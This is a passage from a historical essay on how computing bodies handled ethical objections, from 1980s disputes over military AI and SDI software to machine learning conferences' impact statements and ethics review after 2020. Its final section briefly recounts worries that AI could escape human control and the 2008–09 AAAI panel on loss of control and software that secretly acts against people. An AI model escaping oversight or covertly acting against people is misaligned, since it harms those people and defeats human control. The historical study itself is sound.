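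The editor was stricter about programs. Gordon Novak of the University of Texas offered readers TMYCIN, a small tool for building expert systems. Three days later, in *How to FTP TMYCIN*, Novak (1987) told them without complaint that the editor had cut the code because AIList did not distribute any, and that they could copy the files from a computer in Texas. A reader at Xerox then joined a debate over whether the list should carry source code and bibliographies. Miya dealt with this argument and the one over a weapons workshop in a single message, headed "TMYCIN code and Military AI". To him, at least, they raised related questions about what the list was for.

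On 2 April Laws introduced messages about a program that criticised people's English prose. He noted that one could argue over them but printed them anyway, and the discussion ran for weeks. On 16 April Pat Hayes, an AI researcher known for his work on common-sense reasoning, agreed with Linda Means's complaint about the "horrible output" of these programs. Some readers had suggested using them to teach children, which Hayes wrote "almost makes me agree with Weizenbaum". He argued that a child would quickly learn the program's few superficial rules and then conclude that most problems can be solved without deeper thinking, which he called a dangerous lesson.

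Hayes was arguing about harm to children, a social consequence, and there is no sign of a dispute over whether the subject belonged on AIList. Unlike Tomiyama's, his objection rested on a technical judgement that no program on a personal computer of the time could do something as subtle as criticise style. It also differed in defending AI, which Hayes wanted to see in education, against the "thoughtless use of mediocre code". AAAI's 1984 panel had allowed criticism on much the same terms, since a bad product embarrassed the whole field.

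These rulings do not suggest that Laws singled out military subjects. He removed programs because of their length or form, and sent robotics elsewhere although he thought it belonged to AI. He let the military argument run for at least five days, although he could have sent its writers to ARMS-D at the start. By 20 April, two issues of AIList Digest contained nothing further about it, though the writing program was still under discussion. Laws may have closed the subject, or people may have finished with it.

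Notices about military work continued. On 21 May the list carried *Report on the 1986 Artificial Intelligence and Simulation Workshop* by Richard Modjeski (1987), who worked for the Army's Concepts Analysis Agency. The workshop had met during AAAI's 1986 conference. Announcements and workshop reports were routine, whoever employed their authors, but an objection to one started a debate that eventually had to end. This gave the organisers of military workshops an advantage on any technical list, even one whose moderator treated both sides fairly.

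### Two meetings in Seattle

Jacky was also organising a symposium for CPSR with Doug Schuler, to be held in Seattle on 12 July, four days before the battle management workshop in the same city. Schuler (1987) circulated the call for papers, *Directions and Implications of Advanced Computing*, on 16 March. The organisers asked for papers on the ethical and moral questions that arise where science meets policy, and argued that the social implications of computing, and of AI in particular, made "attempts to separate science and policy" unrealistic. Papers were due on 1 April, two days after Jacky's message to AIList.

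Their call for papers allowed for both kinds of objection. Under defence applications, the organisers listed "Practical Limits to the Automation of War", which concerned reliability, and "Machine Autonomy and the Conduct of War", where an author could argue that machines should not make certain decisions however well they made them. A third topic was whether an automated defence could make war obsolete, as Reagan hoped SDI would. Other headings covered research funding and its alternatives, computerised voting, civil liberties, the future of work and computing for people with disabilities.

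The organisers borrowed the procedures of a technical conference. Authors had to submit complete papers of no more than 6,000 words, which a programme committee, helped by outside referees, would judge on "clarity, insight, significance, and originality". The committee's seven members included Winograd, the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon, who had helped found AI in the 1950s and later won a Nobel prize in economics. None of the criteria required an experiment or a proof, so a philosopher's argument against autonomous weapons could meet them. The call also favoured papers related to AI, which suggests that the organisers wanted AAAI's members in the audience as well as CPSR's.

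The battle management workshop, on 16 July, was by invitation. According to *What AI Can Do for Battle Management*, the synopsis that AI Magazine published in 1988, Pete Bonasso organised the workshop and sent the invited presenters a paper with his opinion of what AI could and could not do in this area, to focus the presentations and discussion. He also meant his account of the results to serve as a list of topics for later workshops. The abilities of AI described in the account include, for example, combining data from different sensors and running simulations that adapt.

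Bonasso's plan therefore included scepticism from the beginning. A speaker who thought some task was beyond AI would have been answering his question, but one who thought AI should stay out of battle management, whatever it could do, would have been off topic. Both would have been on topic at CPSR's symposium. The difference came from who chose the question, and the workshop's organiser did not need to exclude anyone to determine what was on topic.

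| | CPSR's symposium | Battle management workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 July 1987 | 16 July 1987 |
| Sponsor | CPSR | AAAI |
| How speakers came | Open call, with papers refereed | Invitation by the organiser |
| Question put to them | How computing affects society, and what follows for ethics and policy | What AI can and cannot do for battle management |
| Publication | Proceedings, on sale during AAAI's conference | Synopsis in AI Magazine |

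### Who paid

CPSR listed only itself as sponsor in its call. The battle management workshop carried AAAI's name and presumably went through the usual proposal process. AAAI's programme committee had invited members in December 1986 to propose workshops for the Seattle conference, and AIList Digest (1987) published the invitation on 2 January. Cross wrote in his notice that a workshop committee had approved his proposal.

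Events held under AAAI's name did not necessarily receive its money. The association had a separate fund for workshops, and McCarthy decided who got grants from it. His working file, McCarthy (1987), *Workshop proposals*, runs to October 1987 and records grants of more than $100,000 in total, none above $10,000. The recipients included meetings on machine learning, on reasoning in which conclusions can be withdrawn, and on the foundations of AI. A small workshop on logic programming got $1,000 for meals and coffee. Neither Seattle event appears in the file, as a grant or a refusal.

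That is fairly good evidence that McCarthy's fund paid for neither, but it does not rule out other help. Mark Stefik first took a request for money to Raj Reddy, another senior figure in AAAI, who approved a smaller version of it before the office sent Stefik on to McCarthy. Workshops held during the conference could also have used rooms that AAAI had already hired. There is no sign that CPSR asked for a grant and was refused.

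McCarthy gave first priority to proposals in basic AI science and wanted enough detail to judge a workshop's relevance to AI. On 24 March 1987, as the argument on AIList was about to begin, he turned down a request from Manchester for $5,000 to hold a workshop on "Computing Japanese", which would have covered grammar, speech and machine translation, noting that it was "insufficiently related to AI". By that standard, a symposium on voting machines and research funding would have stood little chance, even with a committee chosen partly from AI's leading figures.

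He also required any workshop that emphasised commercial technology to be neutral among suppliers and give them all an equal chance to submit papers. AAAI had no comparable rule for workshops tied to a military customer. The people who wrote the rules had evidently thought about firms using a scientific meeting to sell their products, but they did not see a workshop for the Pentagon as the same problem. McCarthy supported SDI, but nothing in the file suggests that his politics affected a grant.

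CPSR planned to sell the proceedings of its Seattle meeting during AAAI's conference there, where anyone attending Bonasso's workshop could buy them. But CPSR's meeting fell on the same Sunday as an invited workshop on AI in medicine at the University of Washington. The workshop's chairman, Ira Kalet, worked in the university's radiation oncology department, as Jacky did. The workshop would keep up to 90 AI researchers interested in medicine away from CPSR's meeting, where they might have contributed to the topics on medical software and handicapped people.

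### Waldrop's question

AAAI's own *AI Magazine* also published a discussion of responsibility in its Vol. 8 No. 1, dated 15 March 1987. "A Question of Responsibility", by Mitchell Waldrop, was the issue's first article, and the editors listed it among the ordinary articles. Waldrop, a journalist for *Science*, had been on the Dark Ages panel in 1984.

Waldrop began with Isaac Asimov, who as a young man in 1940 was tired of stories in which robots destroy their creators. Asimov wrote instead about robots with engineered safeguards, and he eventually gave them three laws. A robot must not harm a human being, must obey people unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself when the other two laws allow. Waldrop argued that intelligent machines would embody values and assumptions whether or not their programmers meant them to. He concluded that people should think explicitly about which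 values to build in, and suggested they might need "a theory and practice of machine ethics".

This was easier for an AI association to accept than Weizenbaum's request that researchers leave some work undone, because Waldrop, like Buchanan in 1976, gave them something new to work on. Asking which values to build into a machine also assumes that somebody will build it, an assumption that Tomiyama and others on AIList were disputing.

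But when applied to weapons, Waldrop's starting point supports their objection. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to harm a human being, and software that assigned a carrier group's missiles to enemy aircraft would break that law in normal operation.

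## What the 1980s cases had in common

The table lists the main disputes and marks whether critics doubted a system's reliability or objected to its purpose.

| Venue and date | Concern | Kind of objection | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, 1958–59 | Computer scientists' responsibility for weapons | Mostly purpose | ACM Council | Accepted a report and left its committee on stand-by |
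| ACM, 1969–70 | The Vietnam War | Purpose | ACM's officers and conference organisers | Panels on social implications, but no antiwar position |
| Book reviews and a newsletter, 1976 | Speech recognition as a tool for wiretapping | Purpose | Individual AI researchers | Wide discussion, and the research went on |
| National Computer Conference, 1983 | Computers in nuclear war | Mostly reliability | Conference organisers | Refused CPSR a booth |
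| AAAI, 1984 | Inflated promises about AI | Reliability | Conference organisers | A panel, which *AI Magazine* printed |
| ACM, 1984–85 | Public dependence on computers that fail | Reliability | ACM Council | A resolution, then the RISKS Forum |
| *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 1984 | Strategic Computing | Both | DARPA and Congress | The programme continued |
| Universities, 1985–86 | Research money from SDI | Both | Each researcher | Nearly 7,000 signatures, and SDI continued |
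| ACM's magazines and an SDI panel, 1985 | SDI's battle management software | Reliability | Editors and panel members | Magazines printed Parnas's essays, and the panel proposed a looser design |
| RISKS Forum, 1985–87 | SDI, among other dangers | Both | Peter Neumann, moderator | Printed both kinds |
| AIList, 1987 | AAAI's battle management workshop | Purpose | Ken Laws, moderator | Several days of debate, and the workshop went ahead |
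| House subcommittee, 1989 | The FBI's database and tracking facility | Both | FBI | Dropped the tracking, kept the database |

In most of these disputes, the decision-makers could allow discussion of a system but could not stop the system itself. The FBI, DARPA and Congress did have that power, but of the three only the FBI gave up something its critics had opposed.

### Why physicists sounded more certain

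Rebecca Slayton, who studied the Star Wars boycott, also asked why physicists could speak about missile defence with more authority than computer professionals. In *Speaking as scientists*, she argued that physicists treated SDI as a simple system governed by physical laws, while computer professionals treated it as a complex system and talked about how people produce such systems. The physicists reached some agreement, but the computer professionals stayed divided between theory and practice.

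In space, a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path because there is no air to slow the balloon. A physicist who said so was stating a limit that no contractor or budget could remove. A software engineer could say that large programs had always needed correction after people began to use them, but an optimist could answer that the next one would be better managed. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, Slayton explained the difference with Frederick Brooks's phrase "arbitrary complexity". Software has this complexity because it must fit whatever machines and institutions people connect it to, and these follow no general law.

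Jim Horning visited SDI's computing panel in August 1985 and told its members that each tenfold increase in a program's size brought a new set of problems, so experiments with a million lines could not guarantee success with ten million. The rule came from experience, and it surprised them. According to Horning's report in the RISKS Forum, Richard Lipton complained that physicists offered a few billion dollars would promise to improve laser output by nine orders of magnitude, while computer scientists would not promise even one or two for software production.

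Slayton traced the history of this difference in *Arguments that Count* (2013). She used the term "disciplinary repertoire" for the codified knowledge and mathematical rules that experts apply to a new problem. In the 1950s the government's scientific advisers knew that missile defence would need fast computers, but they had no way to analyse the risks of computers, so they assessed the radars and missiles. According to a review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a presidential advisory council approved the data processing of the Nike-Zeus interceptor system, and advisers then ignored the subject for more than a decade. The review also quotes Richard Garwin, the physicist who spoke against SDI at Stanford, who expected missile defences to fail for physical reasons and asked, "why should I waste my time on software?"

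Computer scientists had more standing in the 1980s than in the 1960s. Kanakia's *Who Speaks for Science?* reports a talk in which Slayton compared SDI with the missile defence debate of the late 1960s. Opponents had easily dismissed the computing critics of the 1960s as pessimists. Critics in the 1980s had mathematical models, higher status as scientists and seats on the Defense Department's panels. Parnas resigned from one of those panels.

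Slayton's explanation closely fits the quarrel between Parnas and McCarthy. Parnas claimed "fundamental computer science reasons" for distrusting the software, and pointed to the size of the smallest mathematical description of what software does. This was something like a physicist's law, but the two men did not share a repertoire in which it counted as one.

The boycott fits too, though less securely. *A Commendable Stand* (1985), an October editorial in The Harvard Crimson supporting the pledge, reported that the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses. A majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, as had a third of Harvard's physicists. These figures suggest wide agreement among physicists, but the pledge also included claims about arms control, so signing it was not simply a judgement about physics. Prominent physicists who advised the government also argued on both sides,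 as Cimbala (2014) noted in *Review Essay (No. 21)*.

The explanation accounts less well for who got a hearing. A software engineer's resignation made the front page of the New York Times, and Webber (2014), in *The problem of missile defence*, wrote that the software arguments began to register with the Reagan administration only then. In *Disciplining Technopolitics*, Slayton attributed the computer experts' persuasiveness to their appeal to common sense, since anyone who had used a computer knew that computers fail. But opponents can appeal to common sense too, as McCarthy did when he pointed out that the telephone network worked.

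Outside missile defence, the comparison with physics explains little. Computing's lack of natural laws was not why ACM declined to oppose the Vietnam War. The risk of false matches in the FBI's database follows from arithmetic, which is as general as physics, but the FBI gave up the tracking facility, and false matches were not the main complaint about that. Webber also objected that Slayton left out funding and lobbying. Thompson claimed that military money kept computer scientists quiet, which is a rival explanation for their caution. Testing it would require comparing how much computing and physics each depended on the Pentagon.

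### What became of CPSR

CPSR was largest in 1988–89, with 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members, according to Finn and DuPont. Membership fell to 2,100 in 1991 and 1,800 in 1995. The fear of nuclear war that had brought people in was fading. In 1990 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved the Doomsday Clock, its symbol of how close the world is to catastrophe, from six minutes before midnight to ten, and in 1991 to seventeen.

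Foundations had stopped supporting CPSR, and Eric Roberts, then its secretary, described 1989 as its most serious fiscal crisis. When Gary Chapman left after six years as executive director, CPSR could not afford to replace him at once. Its leaders disagreed over whether to keep its focus on risk and reliability, take up several subjects, or close down.

In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a new group that campaigned for freedom online, gave CPSR $275,000, earmarked for work on civil liberties online. It was the largest single donation in CPSR's history. EFF's founders included Mitch Kapor, who had founded the software company Lotus, and John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead. CPSR's autumn newsletter dropped nearly all of its usual subjects and printed Barlow's essay on hackers, EFF's mission statement and a legal overview of rights online.

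EFF's donation sped up CPSR's shift from nuclear issues to civil liberties, which had already begun. CPSR had published on civil liberties since the mid-1980s, and as early as 1983 Peter Hubbard of the San Jose chapter had complained of a drift away from "the nuclear issue". The donation did not stop CPSR from publicly criticising Lotus Marketplace, a database of households and businesses from the company founded by EFF co-founder Mitch Kapor.

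In February 1991 CPSR's leaders held a retreat to discuss the group's direction. Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the programme on reliability and risk because he thought it wrong to assume that world events had ended interest in computers in critical systems, especially military ones. On 25 February, a Patriot missile defence battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 Americans in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's designers had assumed that it would run for a few hours at a time, but crews in the Gulf War ran it for days. A timing error built up that had never appeared when they restarted the computer every few hours. CPSR's founders had warned about this kind of failure, in which soldiers use a system in conditions its designers did not expect.

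Finn and DuPont argue that CPSR's idea of responsibility changed in these years, as its membership fell. The early members spoke from technical knowledge and asked what computer professionals should refuse to do, even to their own disadvantage. The later organisation tried to change government policy, and Marc Rotenberg lobbied officials from its Washington office. Using terms from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, Finn and DuPont call the early CPSR "substantivist", because it thought a technology carries values of its own and shapes the society that uses it. They call the later CPSR "instrumentalist", because it treated technology as a tool that people could design for good ends. They think this change made it harder for CPSR to oppose a computer industry that said its ends were good.

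Their account explains why Suchman, Winograd and Ornstein were uneasy, but the two terms fit the arguments loosely. Someone who argued that SDI's software would be unreliable could still welcome reliable software, as Parnas did. The objection to the FBI's tracking facility came from the civil liberties work, but it concerned what the technology would do to society even if it worked perfectly. CPSR moved away from the subject its members knew best, but not clearly from questions of purpose.

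The organisation lasted until 2013. In 1991 it started a conference on computers, freedom and privacy, which ACM took over in 1999. The organisation also helped to launch the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which Rotenberg led, in 1994.

### Five expectations

These cases suggest five things to look for in later disputes, though one of them fails on the cases themselves.

A technical body may adopt a reliability objection as its own, but it gives a purpose objection a hearing at most. ACM's Council adopted a statement on reliability in 1984, but it never adopted the antiwar position that members had asked for in 1969. SDI's computing panel recorded in its minutes that critics were "an unpaid 'red team'" who usefully found weak points, and pacifist objections could not have helped the panel in that way. Purpose objections often got a hearing quickly, though. ACM had a committee on weapons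 work in 1958, and Neumann and Laws both printed moral objections to military projects. By contrast, the organisers of the 1983 conference refused CPSR a booth although its message was mostly technical.

The cases do not support a second possible pattern, in which opponents deny that a concern is technical before they dispute its content. McCarthy did both in a single letter in July 1985, as David Smith did in his message to AIList, and the SDI office answered Parnas on the content straight away. People who relied on the denial alone were usually running a venue, like the ACM officers who appealed to its charter, so it is still useful to note who makes the denial.

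The uses a sponsor wants may be treated as technical while objections to them are treated as political. AAAI's battle management workshop is the best example, since the notice for it was routine but Tomiyama's objection started an argument about what the list was for. ACM's magazine is a more mixed case. It printed Thompson's attack on military funding as opinion but Parnas's attack on SDI as a report. According to an index hosted by VLDB, a database research organisation, in July 1985 it ran both Stefik's favourable assessment of Strategic Computing and Kenneth Laudon's study of a national criminal history system, which it classed as research. Critics could therefore have their work treated as technical if they wrote about how systems behave or how organisations build them, and the pattern holds only for objections to a system's purpose.

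The cases most strongly support the idea that a venue will give objections a separate forum. ACM's 1970 conference had panels on social implications, ACM had a special interest group on computers and society, and SDI's critics had RISKS and ARMS-D. Parnas's essays in *Communications of the ACM* and Waldrop's article at the front of *AI Magazine* are exceptions. A separate forum can still reach many people, as RISKS did, but critics who built their own did not always do so. *The Counter-Conference* (2018), a historian's study of the 1971 protest against ACM's Chicago meeting, found that the event attracted little interest among computer scientists.

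Finally, when the threat fades or they lose funding, critics' organisations seem more likely to shrink than their arguments are to lose force. Computer People for Peace had broken up by 1974, and CPSR shrank after 1989. But CPSR's lobbying was often effective while its membership fell, and Cimbala writes that software experts became as important as physicists in assessing missile defence after the Cold War. CPSR's history doesn't show whether the fading threat or the loss of foundation money caused its decline, because both happened at about the same time.

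### The cases that left records

Historians know about these disputes partly because some became famous. Parnas made the front page, and Bowyer turned the MIT debate into a teaching module with video clips. Others are known because somebody kept the papers. Longo reconstructed ACM's 1958 committee from Berkeley's files, and the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records M1633* lists a folder on the Eastport panel among CPSR's records.

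This probably distorts the pattern in two ways. Rejected or unwritten contributions seldom leave a trace, at RISKS or elsewhere, so the venues may look more open than they were. Reliability objections may also be overrepresented among the famous cases, since the best-known critic of the period was an engineer who did not object to defence work. These distortions most affect the expectation about reliability and purpose, because a few forgotten purpose objections that succeeded could overturn it.

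The cases are also nearly all American. Webber, who chairs Scientists for Global Responsibility, complained that Slayton had used only American sources, although British computer professionals in groups such as Electronics and Computing for Peace made the same arguments about software. The British groups worked under different sponsors and associations, so they would be a good test of whether the pattern comes from computing or from the Pentagon's role in American research.

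## Impact statements at machine learning conferences since 2020

Machine learning conferences offer a test of whether the 1980s pattern holds under a different sponsor. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, and by 2020 companies had partly replaced the Pentagon as sponsors of AI research. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) found that almost 39 per cent of the papers at the 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's three main conferences, had at least one author from a company, and 13 per cent had at least one from Google.

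In *It's Time to Do Something*, a 2018 paper from ACM's Future of Computing Academy, Brent Hecht and eleven other computer scientists proposed that peer reviewers make authors confront the negative effects of their research. They argued that conferences share responsibility for the work they promote because they help decide which research gets attention and legitimacy.

Hecht's group asked researchers only to write down what might go wrong, a much smaller demand than Weizenbaum's that they leave some work undone. Referees could also check whether an author had discussed the people a system might hurt.

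### The 2020 rule

In 2020, NeurIPS required every author to add a section on the broader impact of their work, including its ethical aspects and its positive and negative consequences for society. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, quote the organisers' explanation that, as the field's influence grew, researchers had to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as the benefits. The phrase covers objections to both a system's purpose and its reliability.

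NeurIPS (2020) recommended that authors read the white paper and blog post by Hecht's group for motivation and guidance. The impact statement did not count towards the eight-page limit, and anyone submitting very theoretical work could write that a discussion was "not applicable".

The ordinary technical reviewers enforced the rule. According to NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines*, they answered "yes", "no" or "only partially" to whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact. They also reported whether the paper raised ethical concerns, such as unfair bias or "a primary purpose of harm or injury", but were to keep that answer out of the paper's score. If the area chair, who supervised a group of papers, shared the concern, specialists in ethics and machine learning would also review the paper.

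In 2020, NeurIPS could not reject a paper because of its impact section alone. But the call for papers, quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, let the organisers reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) write in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* that rejection solely on ethical grounds became possible only in 2021, but the 2020 call and events that year contradict this.

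NeurIPS 2020 received 9,467 full submissions, according to Synced's *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* (2020). Thirteen went to ethics review. The programme chairs, quoted by the blog Computational Complexity (2021), reported that they rejected four of these for ethical reasons and accepted seven on conditions, such as a clearer discussion of risks or the removal of a problematic dataset. These counts understate how often reviewers had concerns, because a flagged paper reached the ethics specialists only if its technical reviews were strong.

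### What the authors wrote

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They counted words by computer and read every statement of 60 words or fewer to see whether its authors had effectively declined to write one. This was the case for about 10 per cent of all papers, including 25 per cent in theory and 24 per cent in optimization, but only 1 per cent in work on the social aspects of machine learning. Perhaps more surprisingly, three-quarters of the theorists wrote something, although the organisers had excused them.

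The impact statements had a mean length of 169 words and a median of 138. The shortest consisted of the words "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use.

Measuring how many authors named a harm is harder. Ashurst and colleagues found a synonym of "positive" in 90 per cent of statements and a synonym of "negative" in 80 per cent, with averages of 4.6 and 3.6 uses per statement. They called this a crude proxy. The count of negative words would include an author who writes only that negative effects are unlikely, and leave out one who writes that a program could help stalkers but uses no synonym of "negative".

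In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sorted a sample of 300 statements by theme. Bias appeared in 24 per cent, robustness and reliability in 21 per cent, privacy in 19 per cent, the environment in 10 per cent and labour in 6 per cent. They also examined how specific and certain the statements were. Some authors left out negative consequences, denied that there were any, or mentioned them briefly.

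Authors also disagreed about what they had to discuss. Some wrote only about effects on their own technical field, and others only about effects in the next six months or so. The official guidance was limited, and Ashurst and colleagues suspect that some authors confused the section with the "broader impacts" part of a grant application, which is meant to advertise benefits.

Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey of NeurIPS authors in which the great majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Sixteen per cent had asked someone outside for help. Some supporters of the rule said the thinking it prompted was the most valuable part, but the rule also drew a backlash on social media. Most authors evidently treated the statement as a small chore. The conference's incentives encouraged this, since the quality of the statement did not affect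 whether a paper was accepted.

### The checklist and the growth of ethics review

The 2021 chairs dropped the compulsory section after one year, saying that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. They replaced it with a checklist about responsible research, which included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. They got an extra page, which they could also use for another experiment.

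Ethics review expanded at the same time. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reported that the conference had recruited 105 ethics reviewers, more than the year before, and sent them flagged papers whether or not the papers were likely to be accepted. Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs accepted eight on ethical conditions, which the authors all met, and rejected one because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. A separate datasets track rejected another paper partly on ethical grounds. The chairs called the process "educational, not prohibitive". *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (Chen, Mackey and Poland, 2023) reported that the conference had 396 ethics reviewers and 76 emergency volunteers by 2023.

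Whether a paper was flagged for ethics review depended heavily on who read it. In a 2021 experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but they had only three in common. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882), so the committees agreed more than chance predicts, but each missed roughly six in seven of the papers the other flagged. Among flagged papers with two ethics reviews, both specialists saw no ethical issue in about 35 per cent.

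### The rules in 2026

The three main conferences now have different rules on impact statements. The table compares the rules of NeurIPS (2026) with those of ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, and ICLR, which is devoted to learning representations and published the guidelines for its 2027 meeting in 2026.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authors must supply | A checklist, with no separate impact section | An impact statement | An acknowledgement of the code of ethics; an ethics statement is only recommended |
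| Page limit | Discussion of harms counts towards it | Statement does not count | Statement does not count, but may fill one page at most |
| Least an author can write | An answer and a reason for each question | A stock sentence | No statement |
| Weapons and other harmful uses | Bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal | Expects a thoughtful discussion of the risks | Suggests an ethics statement |

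ICML provides a stock sentence in which authors acknowledge that their work may have many consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors may copy it word for word when the consequences are already familiar in machine learning. In *Research Ethics*, ICML's organisers add that authors need not comprehensively address speculative uses of general-purpose methods. ICLR requires authors to state how they used AI tools, but not how their paper might affect other people.

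At NeurIPS and ICML, ethics reviewers can comment on a paper, but only the programme chairs can reject it on ethical grounds, and only in extreme cases. NeurIPS also tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject, and that they should reward authors for being open about harms. This removes a reason for authors to hide harms they already know about, but leaves them little reason to look for others.

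A checklist answer can be very thin. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) answers "N/A" to the question of whether it discusses both positive and negative effects on society, and explains that it covers the benefits but no negative effects or misuse. The accurate answer was "no". The paper's method is a tool for understanding neural networks, so the omission may have done no harm. The review *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises the NeurIPS checklist as tedious and unlikely to reach readers. NeurIPS publishes the completed checklist with the paper, but after the references and appendices.

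### Whether the flags changed any research

The best evidence comes from ICLR, which makes all its submissions and reviews public. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 2,498 submissions that reviewers had flagged for ethics review. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, though total submissions also grew quickly. They also found 446 later public versions of flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn, and compared each with the original.

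In 217 cases the authors made no visible change related to the concern, and in 153 they mainly changed the wording. Only 76, or 17 per cent, changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing people's identities from data or adding a safety test. Nishi and colleagues also read 25 review histories in full and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

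Some of the 370 unchanged projects probably needed no change, since ethics specialists at NeurIPS often found nothing wrong with flagged papers. The study also leaves out authors who abandoned a project or changed a paper to get it accepted, and flags may have affected them more. It still shows that rejected authors can usually take the same research to another conference. Nishi and colleagues want authors to tell the next conference about earlier ethics flags. NeurIPS already had a similar rule for ordinary criticism in 2020, which required authors to declare an earlier rejection and explain what they had changed.

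### Expertise, politics and neutrality

In December 2020, after the first rejections, the machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos asked on Twitter how anyone would guard against ideological bias in ethics reviews, and since when conferences had been "in the business of policing the perceived ethics of technical papers". Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, replied that such critics would not admit that they lacked skill in qualitative work. She questioned the critics' competence but did not answer the question about bias. New Vision Tech News (2020) reproduced the exchange in *scientific conferences in the business of policing the perceived ethics*.

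The 2021 experiment supports part of Domingos's worry. If a second committee usually misses what the first one flags, a flag depends partly on luck, and authors can fairly complain. This is not evidence of ideological bias, though, and technical reviewers are notoriously inconsistent too. The chairs that year seem to have had the complaint in mind when they wrote that their goal was "not to police submissions".

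Expertise was a problem for both authors and organisers. Someone who proves a theorem about optimization may not know who will use it, and knowing the mathematics does little to help predict effects on employment or policing. The programme chairs of NAACL, a language technology conference, valued ethics review but concluded in their *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* that a programme committee was "not the best group" to do it. They wanted most of it done before submission. Nishi and colleagues also favour early review, because authors have usually collected the data and run the experiments by the time reviewers see a paper.

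Supporters of the rule replied that a conference also makes a choice when it ignores harm. A committee that accepts a face-recognition paper for its accuracy alone gives the work prestige without considering the people the system might identify. Hecht's group made this argument about shared responsibility, and the organisers of the Boulder counter-conference had made a similar one against ACM in 1971. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks review was neutral before 2020, but it does not show that a paragraph by the author, checked by someone with no training in the subject, helps committees choose better.

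### How the case fits the five expectations

The 1980s cases suggested that a technical body would at most hear objections to a system's purpose. NeurIPS went further when it barred research meant mainly to make weapons more lethal, a position ACM never took. The ban is narrow, since researchers working on missile defence could say that their goal was to stop missiles. For nearly all other research, the conferences ask authors to discuss any harm and then publish the work.

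As in the 1980s, social concerns are handled separately from the technical work. Authors first put them in a section after the main text and later in a checklist after the appendices, and a second group of reviewers deals with them. In 2021, however, NeurIPS added the ethics reviewers to each flagged paper's committee, which brought those reviewers closer to the decision than the readers of RISKS or ARMS-D ever were.

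There is weaker support for the expectation that people treat a sponsor's uses of research as technical and objections to those uses as political. Authors wrote more readily about benefits than harms, but these were mostly not benefits to a sponsor, and the 2020 rule called for both benefits and harms.

Domingos objected to ethics review itself and did not dispute the harm in any particular paper. In the 1980s, the people who made this kind of objection usually ran the venue, but the people running NeurIPS had introduced the review. No critics' organisation ran the reform, so the expectation that such organisations shrink when a threat fades or money runs out does not apply.

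## AI safety's claim to be a technical subject

Impact statements cover the harm a single paper might do, whereas AI safety grew out of a worry about the whole field, that researchers would one day build a system capable enough to escape their control. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, warned in 1960 that as machines became more efficient, the catastrophe of their dominance came "nearer and nearer", according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the modern version of this worry to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who expected superhuman AI to turn out either very well or catastrophically, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that nobody could control a superintelligence built with current methods.

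### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Barbara Grosz, Tom Dietterich and Andrew Ng, but not Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, published their interim findings in August 2009 as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. One of the panel's three groups considered loss of control. Its members read earlier work on an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and on formal versions of Asimov's laws, the subject of Waldrop's 1987 article in *AI Magazine*. They doubted that an explosion or a large-scale loss of control would happen, and suggested that AI researchers tell the public about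 "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". They also thought research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable because it could reduce unexpected outcomes.

The other groups discussed nearer-term issues: malicious software that might learn about people and then secretly act against them, and legal liability when machines made or advised on decisions about medical treatment or weapons targeting.

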